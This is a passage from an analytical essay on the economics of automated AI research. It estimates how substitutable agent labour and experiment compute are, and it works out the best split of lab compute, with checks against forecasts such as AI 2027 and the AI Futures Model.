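| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

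The numbers in brackets are standard errors. Except in the last row, they come from simulations meant to reflect errors in the underlying data. On the full dataset, both versions rule out σ = 1 at the 95 percent level, but one estimate is above 1 and the other is below, so random error can't explain the disagreement.

The last row addresses a possible confounder. Something that makes researchers more productive could raise both their wages and the compute each one uses, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used local wages for skilled workers to isolate pay changes that came from outside the lab. The results hardly changed, but in the near-frontier version the first-stage F-statistic, which measures how well local wages predict a lab's relative costs, was 9.9. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 10 means the prediction is weak.

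Adjusting the compute price lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which turns the inputs from substitutes into slight complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. At α = 0.5, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 300. The σ estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to distinguish from 1.

### Why the two versions disagree

Suppose that over several years compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. A lab's staff stays the same size, while its research compute and its final training runs both grow a hundredfold. If we measure experiments in raw compute, σ is 2, because the lab bought a hundred times as much when the price fell tenfold. If we count near-frontier experiments instead, each one needs a hundred times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much relative to wages. The lab can still run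 the same number of them with the same staff despite the higher price, so σ is 0.

In both versions, the lab's spending on compute rose relative to its spending on wages. If research needs computation in general, which has become cheaper, this rise is evidence that labs are substituting compute for researchers. If research needs experiments close to the size of the final run, which have become more expensive, the rise is evidence of complementarity, because labs are spending more on those experiments instead of replacing them with researchers' work.

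Whitfill and Wu had no actual data on research compute in their regressions, and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the doubtful press figure for OpenAI in 2024. The regressions compare each lab with itself over time, so an error in this ratio would have little effect on the estimates if it were the same every year, but a large effect if the true ratio changed. In the example, if the lab's research compute really grew only tenfold, compute's share of spending would have stayed constant, and both versions would give σ = 1.

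The assumption is a bigger problem for the near-frontier version. If K is always T ÷ 3, the left side of the second equation becomes ln T − ln H − ln 3. Training compute then appears on both sides, and σ depends entirely on how headcounts moved with relative wages after accounting for training compute. The number of experiments, meant to be one of the two inputs, never changes for any lab. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

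It also undermines their test of which version is better. They reason that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. A large change was likely even if raw compute were the right input, because the regression calculates research compute from training compute.

The baseline, with σ = 2.58 and α = 0.5, implies that a lab with no experiment compute would still make progress at about 32 percent of its usual pace. Some research can progress without experiments, such as rewriting code to run faster, but this is hard to believe of pretraining research. Software progress could explain part of the high estimate. If better algorithms made each unit of compute ten times as useful over the same period, the effective price of compute in the example would have fallen a hundredfold and effective research compute would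 have grown a thousandfold, which lowers σ from 2 to 1.5.

Both versions also assume that labs choose the cheapest mix of chips and staff at market prices, and that all employees are equally skilled. Either assumption could bias the results, and the first fails when a lab can't get chips or hire people as fast as it wants. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. That seems right, and the constant ratio alone justifies giving the near-frontier estimate very little weight.

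### Borrowed numbers and expert guesses

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the best-known estimate of σ in this debate came from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) had put σ between labour and capital at 0.7. Writers at Epoch AI borrowed this figure because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. They argued that complementarity this strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson reconstructs the argument with ρ = −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Without rounding, a σ of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = −0.43 and a ceiling of 5. Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

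AI researchers' guesses cover much of the same range. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* estimated that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster in a lab with abundant AI labour but limited compute, though they stressed how unsure they were. If "abundant" means practically unlimited and α is 0.5, their estimates correspond to ρ between −1 and −0.23.

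The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards, combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function. The function's shape depends largely on two judgements: how much research would slow down with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how much it would speed up with unlimited coding labour.

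Suppose researchers said that progress would be three times slower with a tenth of the compute and 15 times faster with unlimited labour. The basic CES function fits both answers only if ρ = −0.36 and α = 0.38. If the second answer were 100 times faster instead, the values would be ρ = −0.19 and α = 0.42.

The question about a tenth of the compute provides little information about ρ by itself. At α = 0.5, cutting compute to a tenth leaves a lab with 32 percent of its pace if ρ is 0 and 24 percent if ρ is −0.4, and few people could guess accurately enough to tell those apart. Most of the information about ρ therefore comes from the question about unlimited labour, a situation nobody has experienced. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for the speedup from unlimited labour runs from 2-fold to 201-fold, which at α = 0.5 corresponds to values of ρ from −1 to −0.13. Their central value for ρ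 is −0.155, but the speedup interval includes nearly every ceiling in the table.

The model treats research taste separately from coding labour, so unlimited coding labour and unlimited research labour would produce different speedups. Taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It multiplies the output of the CES function, so a lab can run out of useful coding work and still speed up by choosing better experiments. The AI Futures Project expects better coding automation to matter less and less as experiment compute becomes scarce, and taste to drive most of any later acceleration.

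### Davidson's case against borrowed estimates

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, higher than most economic estimates. An earlier Forethought report assumed 0, which he now considers a bit too high.

His concern about extrapolation is well founded. Economists typically estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise the ratio of labour to compute by several orders of magnitude. Nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and economists use it partly because it is mathematically convenient. But the argument doesn't show that ρ is higher than the estimates suggest. Substitution could become harder as labour grows, for example because the lab uses up the easy ways of saving compute first. The range of possible values for ρ should therefore be widened in both directions.

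Studies that follow an economy for longer also tend to find higher values of ρ, and a Cobb-Douglas function, with ρ = 0, describes long-run growth well. Davidson cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that businesses can't make good use of extra workers at first but later invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. A lab full of fast automated researchers might reorganise its research in days or weeks instead of decades.

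This is a good reason to expect more substitution after the first few months than at the start. It is weaker evidence that the ceiling disappears. In long-run economic data, capital grows along with labour, so we can't tell from them what happens when one stays fixed. Reorganising research may also require its own experiments. For example, a lab that replaces large tests with small ones has to check that the small ones predict the result of a large run.

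Davidson uses a thought experiment to show that a hard ceiling can't be literally true. Infinitely many AI workers could do all the arithmetic of a training run by reasoning, which would replace experiment compute with labour entirely. He accepts that this isn't practical. It is even less practical when workers and experiments share the same chips. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 200 billion operations to write one token, so working out a single multiplication by reasoning would take at least 200 billion times as much compute as doing it directly.

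Davidson also makes a stronger objection, that economic estimates describe what happens when a business adds workers, while AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. He cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which asked eight AI researchers to estimate how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was that it would progress six times as fast.

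Eight guesses are weak evidence for the number, but the objection is sound. Better researchers can learn more from the same experiments, which counting researchers misses. This doesn't imply a higher ρ. If skill multiplies the whole function, as taste does in the AI Futures Project's model, ρ stays the same and the ceiling rises. With the manufacturing estimate, a sixfold gain would raise the ceiling from about 6 to about 34. That may be too high, because part of the gain probably comes from the best employees getting more work done, which the CES function already counts as labour. Extra speed helps less, since experiments take as long as before.

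Davidson also rejects some values of ρ because they produce ceilings he finds implausible (below 10) or somewhat implausible (below 30). He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do, such as replacing large experiments with smaller ones. He points out that a washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

This is the weakest of the main arguments, because the ceiling itself is in dispute. Forethought's own interviews gave speedups of 2 to 20 times, all below 30. The argument also depends on α. A ceiling of at least 10 requires ρ above −0.3 at α = 0.5, but above about −0.18 at α = 0.67. Someone confident that abundant labour could speed up research tenfold would therefore need to know how much experiments matter today before drawing a conclusion about ρ. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks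 that position is worth exploring.

His remaining two objections are about what kind of research a lab would do. The first is that research needs experiments, not raw compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. The strength of this objection depends on whether near-frontier experiments are necessary. The second is that a lab has several routes to better AI and needs only one that avoids the compute bottleneck. It might improve scaffolding or learn to extrapolate from tiny runs, and direct its labour to whichever route needs the fewest experiments. The AI Futures Project says its model leaves out a shift toward less compute-intensive research, which could speed up progress.

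How far this can go depends on whether one route can replace the others. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes that each use compute. If both start out using the same amount and AI research cuts one to almost none, total compute use falls by only about half, and progress stalls until the other improves too. Faster inference code, for instance, can't make up indefinitely for a poor pretraining method. A lab with abundant labour could get a large burst of progress from research that needs few experiments and then face the original bottleneck again.

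The objections are good reasons not to apply a manufacturing estimate directly to AI research. They support a wide range for ρ that includes 0, and a ceiling that rises as researchers improve, but they don't establish that ρ is above −0.2.

### Measurements that could settle it

The most direct method is an experiment inside a lab. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. Random assignment would avoid the main problem with the historical data, which is that labs chose both quantities in response to prices and expectations. Such an experiment is expensive, so they suggest replacing human labour with AI labour. Whitfill and Wu also hope to run randomized trials.

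The cheapest proposed way to estimate the parameters is to survey research managers, asking how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with twice as much of both. Doubling both inputs doubles Y in the CES function, so if managers expect only 50 percent more progress from doubling both, the overall penalty λ is about 0.58. The other two answers, corrected for this penalty, determine α and ρ.

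A survey like this could give a useful estimate of α, but probably not of ρ. The table shows how much the pace would increase if a lab doubled only its researchers, at α = 0.5 and without a penalty.

| ρ | Ceiling | Gain from twice as many researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 2 | 33% |
| −0.4 | about 6 | 38% |
| −0.2 | 32 | 40% |
| 0 | none | 41% |

A manager would have to guess the effect to within about one percentage point to distinguish a ceiling of 32 from no ceiling. A randomized trial that only doubled labour would have the same problem, and normal variation between teams would hide a difference that small. With a hundred times as much labour, the predicted speedups are 2, 3.9, 6 and 10, which would be much easier to tell apart in a trial.

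A lab could give some teams a hundred times as many tokens for a trial, though it could not hire a hundred times as many people. One two-day search by Chen and colleagues cost about $960 in tokens and $300 in experiments. Starting from that scale, a trial could test every combination of 1, 10 and 100 times the tokens with 1, 10 and 100 times the experiment compute. Running all nine combinations once would cost about $420,000 at the same prices, and ten repetitions would cost $4.2 million, both small sums for a frontier lab. Combinations that scale both inputs equally would measure the parallelization penalty, and the others would measure how well one input replaces the other.

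The result would apply to research on small models. Measuring σ for changes to a frontier model would require larger experiments, and increasing their compute a hundredfold would be infeasible. A lab could instead hold experiment compute at its normal level for some teams, cut it to a tenth or a hundredth for others, and vary the number of agents in each group.

The design would also have to account for the trial's length and for ideas shared between teams. If Jones's hypothesis is right, a trial that lasts a few days will make substitution look harder than it is, because teams won't have time to find methods that suit a large supply of labour. If teams read one another's results, those with few agents will benefit from the discoveries of those with many, and the measured effect of labour will be too small. Cunningham and colleagues also raise the question of whether the need for experimental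 compute grows with the size of final training runs. To answer it, a lab would have to repeat the trial as its models grew.

Labs could also improve on the historical estimates without running experiments, by using their own records of research compute. Replacing the constant ratio with those figures would let the number of near-frontier experiments vary from year to year, so the second regression could measure what it was meant to measure. Data on research inference would add a newer source of variation, because the price of AI labour is changing much faster than researchers' wages ever did. If labs spend a growing share of their research budgets on agents as agents get cheaper, that would suggest σ is above 1, while a shrinking share would suggest it is below 1. Both inferences assume that the agents' skills and range of tasks stay roughly the same. Those have also been changing quickly,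 so an analyst would need to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better agents.

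## The split that maximizes research output

Nobody knows σ for AI research, but a lab can calculate the best split between experiments and agents for each possible value of σ, and how much research it would lose by assuming the wrong value.

At the best split, an extra chip would speed up research by the same amount whether it went to agents or to experiments. If it would help more in experiments, the lab should move chips from agents to experiments until the two gains are equal. Moving chips normally does equalize the gains, because the more chips a use has, the less it gains from another.

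This rule can also be stated in shares. Suppose 1 percent more experiment compute would speed up research by 0.6 percent, and 1 percent more research inference would speed it up by 0.2 percent. Experiments should then get three times as many chips as agents, because at that split one more chip adds the same amount in either use. Cunningham and colleagues use this link between spending and output to estimate α. Agents and experiments run on the same chips at the same price, so here the shares of spending equal the shares of chips.

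### Deriving the split

The derivation here is new, though it follows the steps that Whitfill and Wu use for a lab choosing between chips and staff. The difference is that labour now costs chips instead of wages. Let K be experiment compute, I research inference and a the research labour that a lab gets from each unit of inference compute, so that L = a × I. The CES function becomes

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)(aI)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

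and the total K + I is fixed. An extra unit of compute adds αK^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ) to research if it goes to experiments, and (1 − α)a^ρ × I^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ) if it goes to agents. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

K ÷ I = (α ÷ (1 − α))^σ × a^(1−σ)

With Cobb-Douglas, σ is 1 and the last term disappears. Experiments get a share α of the chips and agents get 1 − α, however good the agents are. Making agents 1,000 times as productive multiplies the output of every split by the same factor, so the best split stays the same.

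For any other σ, the best split depends on the quality of the agents. The table shows what happens when a rises from 1 to 1,000 in a lab with α = 0.5. At a = 1, an even split is best at every σ. The last two columns give the pace of research as a multiple of the starting pace.

| σ | ρ | Best share for experiments | Pace if the lab keeps the even split | Pace at the best split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
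| 2.58 | 0.61 | about 0.002% | 330 | 645 |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 32 | 32 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 76% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 88% | 4.9 | 7.2 |

If agents and experiments are complements, agents should get a smaller share of the chips as they improve, because the lab already has far more labour than its experiments can use well. When agents have become 1,000 times as productive and the chips are split evenly, one more chip for experiments adds four times as much research as one more chip for agents at ρ = −0.2, and 16 times as much at ρ = −0.4.

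Total research labour can grow even as the agents' share of chips shrinks. At ρ = −0.2, the agents' share falls from 50 to 24 percent, but each chip does 1,000 times as much work, so total labour is 480 times what it was.

The result applies when agents supply more labour per chip. Agents can also get better at choosing experiments, which makes each unit of experiment compute more valuable. If this value rose by the same factor as a, the best split would not change.

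### The cost of a wrong split

Small errors in the split slow research only slightly, because near the best split the last chip adds almost the same amount of research in either use. The lab with ρ = −0.2 and agents 1,000 times as productive as at the start should give experiments 76 percent of its chips. If it gives them 66 percent, research is 3 percent slower than it could be. The loss is 15 percent if experiments get half the chips, and 56 percent if they get 20 percent. Giving experiments too many chips can be just as harmful, with a loss of 24 percent if they get 95 percent.

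A lab can therefore do fairly well without knowing ρ exactly. If it chooses 76 percent because it believes ρ is −0.2 and the true value is −0.4, it loses about 6 percent of its possible progress. A mistake about whether the inputs are complements or substitutes does much more damage. If they were really substitutes, with σ at 2.58, the lab would lose three quarters of its possible progress by choosing the same 76 percent.

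### Testing the margin

A lab could also look for the best split by trial and error, without estimating σ. It would give its agents more inference compute, measure how much experiment compute this saves, and compare the amount saved with the amount added.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report a small test of this trade-off in *TasteVal*. In their benchmark, the model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them on a single H100, with 40 GPU-hours per attempt. In one version, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 could not go idle between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model used the extra tokens to search more of the literature, predict results in advance and list conditions for stopping a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, but the total cost of an attempt rose by 53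 percent.

At that price the extra thinking didn't pay for itself. An efficiency gain of 1.38 saves about 11 of the 40 GPU-hours, worth $28 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Their other cost figures imply that the extra thinking cost roughly $140. If each experiment had needed five times as much compute and the agent's work had stayed the same, the saving would have matched the cost. So more thinking could be worth its cost for experiments on hundreds of H100s, even if it isn't for experiments on one.

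The 95 percent interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true gain could be zero. Token costs can also change quickly. In preliminary runs, a minor change that made better use of stored transcripts cut the cost of running the model that designs the experiments to about a fifth, without measurably affecting its performance.

*AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes another way to replace experiments with inference. An agent can usually propose far more candidate solutions than it has the compute to run, so a second model judges which ones to run. Agents with the best of these judges matched an unguided agent's 24-hour result in roughly 15 hours. By the equal-value rule, the judge is worth using as long as it uses less compute than the roughly nine hours of running time it saves. Some of the judges also ran small pilot experiments, so the saving didn't come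 from reasoning alone.

### Human researchers who don't use chips

Human researchers supply labour without using inference compute. With human labour H included, L = H + aI, and the best split satisfies

K ÷ (I + H/a) = (α ÷ (1 − α))^σ × a^(1−σ)

The term H/a is the compute that agents would need to do the humans' work. In effect, the lab has that much extra compute already assigned to research labour, so it needs less of its real compute for agents. If the humans already supply more labour than the rule calls for, the lab should run no agents.

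As agents improve, H/a shrinks and the earlier result changes. The next table assumes α = 0.5 and starts from a lab where humans do all the research and every research chip runs experiments. The first column shows the labour that agents would supply if they had all the chips, as a multiple of the human staff's labour.

| Agents' potential labour | Best share for agents, ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
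| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 21% | 18% |
| 10 | 45% | 35% | 28% |
| 100 | about 50% | 31% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 24% | 12% |

In the first row, moving 1 percent of the chips to agents would add 1 percent to labour and take 1 percent from experiments, so the lab would gain nothing. As agents improve, their best share of compute rises, even when agents and experiments are complements. It falls only after the agents greatly outnumber the human staff. At ρ = −0.2, it peaks at about 35 percent, when the agents could do roughly 15 times the work of the human staff. The growth in OpenAI's share of compute for internal coding agents in 2026 is not evidence that σ is above 1, because a lab with complementary inputs would also increase that share at first.

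Adding human and agent labour together assumes that agents can do everything humans can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) instead divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 in the main calibration. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited agents raise research labour only about sixfold, because humans must still do the other half.

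Tasks that only humans can do make extra agents less valuable. Suppose agents supply ten times as much labour as humans. In Tadepalli's model, adding 1 percent more agents then increases research labour by 0.19 percent if AI can do half of the tasks, and by 0.91 percent if it can do all of them. If research labour and experiments combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with α = 0.5, experiments should get 84 percent of the chips in the first case and 52 percent in the second. So the best share of chips for agents can rise when they learn new tasks, but may fall when they do the same tasks with less compute.

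### Parallelization penalties

If the parallelization penalty applies to the whole function, as in Whitfill and Wu's model, the best split doesn't change, because the split that maximizes Y also maximizes Y^λ.

A penalty on labour alone favours experiments. Under Cobb-Douglas, labour's exponent falls from 1 − α to (1 − α)λ, and the best share for experiments becomes

α ÷ [α + (1 − α)λ]

At α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, the best share of compute for experiments is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent without a penalty for duplicated work. At ρ = −0.2 with the same penalty, the best share starts at about 65 percent. If each chip can run 1,000 times as many copies of the agents, it rises to 77 percent, almost the same as without the penalty. The penalty reduces the thousandfold gain in copies to a 32-fold gain in labour, so the lab has less reason to move chips away from agents. If the thousandfold gain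 comes from faster copies, which don't duplicate more work, the best share is about 86 percent.

The penalty could also be a hard limit. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a lab can productively coordinate only a finite number of researchers at any moment. He treats useful research input as the smaller of the input the lab has and the input its methods for dividing and recombining work can handle. If agents on 10,000 chips already reach the coordination limit, the lab should allocate no more than that to agents, even if the formula gives 24,000.

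The remaining chips might not be much use for experiments either. Trammell points out that some steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without necessarily making each run shorter. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly note that more time lets a researcher learn from each result before designing the next experiment, whereas more chips only allow more experiments per round. If both agents and experiments have reached their limits, the equal-value rule suggests moving chips out of research, for example to serve customers, or using them to develop better ways of coordinating agents.

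Time and the number of workers also compete for the same budget. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, works out how to divide a compute budget C = N × t between N parallel workers and a running time of t. It assumes that performance depends on

log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

where γ and β measure how quickly the benefits of time and workers arrive. The best N and t both grow with the square root of the budget, so with four times the compute, a lab should run twice as many workers for twice as long. A lab that needs an answer by Friday can't do that. It has to put the extra compute into more workers, where it achieves less.

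### Final training runs and the deadline problem

The best split maximizes research output for a given amount of research compute, but a lab also has to decide how much compute to give to research. Whitfill and Wu separate the two decisions. The lab first plans its training, inference and total research effort over time, then finds the cheapest way to do that much research. The basic formula fits the second decision because the best ratio of experiments to agents doesn't depend on how much research the lab does.

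But the two decisions aren't fully independent. If useful experiments have to be near-frontier, a larger final run means every experiment needs more compute. In that case, at ρ = −0.2, a lab that makes its final runs ten times as large should raise experiments' share of research compute from 50 to about 59 percent, even if its agents haven't changed.

The larger difficulty is timing. A modeller at the AI Futures Project has observed that a lab that wants the best possible model at the end of the year should use all its chips for experiments at first and then switch all of them to training. A discovery helps a training run only if it comes before the run starts, so the lab gains nothing by starting the run early with some of its chips or by continuing research during the run.

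Suppose a lab has a year in which to use all its chips first for research and then for training a final model, and software efficiency grows tenfold a year during the research. The model's effective compute is the efficiency when training starts multiplied by the compute used in training. Delaying the start by a day raises efficiency by 0.63 percent but removes one day of training. These effects cancel when 158 days remain, because one day is 0.63 percent of 158. The lab should therefore do research for almost seven months and train for a little over five. If efficiency grew 1,000-fold a year, it should train only for the last 53 days.

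Real labs don't work towards a single date. A lab that stopped all research for five months would have nothing new for its next model, while competitors would keep releasing theirs. The modeller also found it unnatural to build a schedule of deadlines into a forecast. A forecast can instead spread the compute used for training evenly over the year. If final runs use half of the chips for three months, they take an average of 12.5 percent of the year's compute. But choosing the size of the run, its length and the amount of research together is still hard, because the software efficiency available for a run depends on decisions the lab made months earlier.

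### Longer training or longer reasoning

Extra training can raise a by reducing the inference that agents need. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* examines how much training and inference a lab should buy to reach a given performance at the lowest total cost.

Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 arithmetic operations) for training and 100 for inference, and ten times as much training would let it use a tenth as much inference. It could then use 10 zettaFLOP for each and reach the same performance with a total of 20 instead of 101. More generally, if raising training compute by n orders of magnitude cuts inference compute by m orders of magnitude, training should get m ÷ (m + n) of the total, which is half when m and n are equal.

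This optimum is also fairly flat, so a moderately wrong split wastes little compute. If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the inference compute needed by a factor of a hundred, training should get two thirds of the total. A lab that divides 300 zettaFLOP evenly could then reach the same performance with about 283, so the even split uses about 6 percent more than necessary. Epoch AI concludes that training and inference should use roughly similar amounts of compute unless the rate of exchange between them is very far from one to one.

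According to Epoch AI, the main risk is that the known ways of trading training compute for inference compute reach their limits. A model can become too small to hold the knowledge it needs, however long the lab trains it. The calculation also assumes that the lab can predict demand, and it leaves out memory bandwidth limits on inference.

If a lab uses the same model to serve customers and run research agents, it should count both kinds of inference when deciding how long to train the model. If customers account for nine tenths of inference, doubling the number of agents raises the total by only 10 percent, which barely changes how long the lab should train. A lab that trains a separate model for its agents has to justify the whole training run by the inference it saves on research or by the better work the model does. The lab also has to wait for the run to finish before its agents can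 use the new model.

Longer training therefore affects the research split both by taking chips from research now and by raising a once the new model is ready. If agents and experiments are complements, the higher a shifts the best split towards experiments. A complete solution would have to jointly choose how much compute goes to final training, experiments, research inference and serving customers over time. *GATE* simulates the division between training and inference as AI automates the economy. Tadepalli, whose model has only inference compute, leaves the allocation among all the roles of compute in AI research to future work.

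## The splits that forecasts and takeoff models assume

Anyone forecasting automated AI research has to assume something about how a lab divides its compute, but few modellers calculate the best division. Some choose the shares by judgement or hold them constant. In other models, running more agents doesn't reduce the compute available for experiments.

### AI 2027's usage table

For the AI 2027 scenario, Dean projects how a leading lab would divide its compute among six uses. Dean calls this part of the work "a best guess not an informed forecast" and has more confidence in the parts on chip production and on running agents. The last row of the table is calculated from Dean's shares, and some columns add to 99 because of rounding.

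| Share of the lab's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 22% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 21% | 28% | 35% |
| Automated researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
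| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Agents' share of research compute | 20% | 38% | 40% | 30% | 22% | 18% | 15% |

The lab's compute grows from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Compute for experiments rises from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 5.3 million, and compute for agents rises from 2,500 to 900,000. Dean raises the share for experiments because they become a tighter bottleneck as AI takes over research labour, and limits agents to 6 percent for the same reason.

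The chips for the extra experiments come from training runs and customers, not from agents, whose share also rises slightly. Between 2026 and the end of 2027, experiments gain 29 percentage points, while training runs lose 20 and customers lose 15. Dean expects the lab to do no large pretraining runs in 2027 and to delay releasing its best models because they are so useful internally. The table therefore depends heavily on how far a lab would neglect its customers to speed up research. If training, synthetic data, customers and monitoring kept their 2026 shares, research would get only 10 percent of the lab's compute instead of 41 percent.

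In Dean's forecast, the agents' share of research compute doubles to 40 percent by 2026 and then falls to 15 percent. If agents and experiments are complements, the best share for agents in a lab with human staff also rises and then falls. Dean didn't derive the shares from a formula, so the resemblance isn't evidence that agents and experiments are complements.

Experiment compute per researcher hardly changes. Dean assumes the lab has about 1,000 employees in 2024, with 10 H100-equivalents each for experiments. At the end of 2027, it runs 600,000 AI copies, with about 9 H100-equivalents each. But the copies think dozens of times as fast as people, so each has far less experiment compute for the amount of thinking a person does in an hour.

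### Checking the early rows

Dean's starting point for experiments looks much too low. For 2024, Dean assigns them 4 percent of OpenAI's compute, or about $0.2 billion of the $5.4 billion listed. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that experiments took at least $2 billion, which is 29 percent of OpenAI's combined spending on R&D and inference compute. Dean assigns 40 percent to training runs, while Epoch AI's estimates suggest that final runs took only about 7 percent of that combined spending.

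Much of the difference probably comes from how compute is classified. Dean supports the 40 percent with two examples: a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, and reinforcement learning on 100,000 H100s for two and a half months. Together these use 650,000 chip-months. But 40 percent of the lab's 250,000 chips for a year is 1.2 million chip-months, so the examples account for just over half of the share. The other 550,000 chip-months are 18 percent of the lab's compute. They could include derisking runs and other work that counts as experiments when compute is classified by purpose.

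If the same fraction of training compute were actually used for experiments at the end of 2027, experiments would have 44 percent of the lab's compute instead of 35, and agents would have 12 percent of research compute instead of 15. This changes the final split only slightly, but it changes the trend more, because a lab that already used 29 percent of its compute for experiments in 2024 would not need to increase that share ninefold to reach Dean's figure for late 2027.

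The available figures for 2026 allow only a rough check of the agents' share of compute. With 3,000 researchers, the middle estimate for OpenAI's spending on agents in August was $1.4 billion a year, or about 3 percent of the $50 billion it committed to compute. Dean's figure for the year is 4 percent. If agent use then rose fourfold by October, as the reported medians suggest, agents would have accounted for more than a tenth of OpenAI's compute, well above Dean's 6 percent for 2027. OpenAI may therefore already have passed the point at which Dean expected a lab to stop adding agents.

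That would put agent use ahead of the schedule in the AI 2027 scenario, even though AI progress overall is behind it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August update from the forecasters behind AI 2027, estimates that progress has run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

### Constant shares in the AI Futures Model

AI 2027's original timelines model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so the shares of compute that Dean assigned to experiments did not affect its dates. The AI Futures Project added experiment compute as an input in its December 2025 model, and this change alone delayed the expected arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI better than a lab's best programmers, by about a year.

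The newer model divides compute in constant percentages between training, experiments and automated coders. Thomas Kwa, who later built a simpler model at METR, summarised its equations in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. The main equation for the split combines experiment compute K and coding labour L into "experiment throughput":

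X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

This is the CES function with a parallelization penalty on each input, so doubling experiment compute counts as a 1.57-fold increase and doubling coding labour counts as a 1.41-fold increase.

L comes from another CES function, which combines many kinds of coding task. Within each task, people and AI can replace one another once the AI is capable enough. The exponent between tasks is −2, giving an elasticity of substitution of one third, so a surplus of one kind of code does little to make up for a shortage of another. The model optimally distributes human coders and the compute for automated coders across tasks, but it doesn't change the total compute for coders.

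Research effort is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste. The default gives a median researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7. If α is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, increasing both tenfold would multiply throughput by 3.75, so replacing median taste with top human taste would raise research effort by about as much.

In Kwa's summary, AI taste depends on effective training compute, and using it takes no inference. But an automated researcher choosing experiments needs inference to read, reason and compare alternatives. The share for automated coders therefore covers only part of research inference. When taste drives progress, the model counts the compute used to train the AI but not the compute the AI uses to think about experiments. If good judgement required long reasoning, the model would understate how much compute agents need.

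### Why the modellers didn't optimize

A reader of the forum post asked why the model didn't assume that labs allocate compute optimally. A modeller replied that the team had expected this change to affect the results less than other improvements would. It was also unclear what "optimal" should mean when a lab is both doing research and preparing a training run, and optimizing the allocation might have added variables to the model's system of differential equations.

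The throughput equation gives some support to the judgement that optimizing the split matters little. Suppose again that α is 0.5, that agents do all the coding, and that K and L both equal 1 when research compute is evenly split. The best share for experiments is then 56 percent. If agents become 1,000 times as productive per chip, the best share rises to 68 percent, but a lab that stays at 56 percent loses only about 2 percent of its throughput. The loss is much larger if the constant share is far from the best one, reaching 22 percent when experiments get 95 percent of research compute.

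The modeller also proposed testing the constant shares by calculating how many extra experiment chips would make up for losing one chip from the automated coders. If the allocation were optimal, the answer would always be one, but the modeller bet that this isn't the case in the model.

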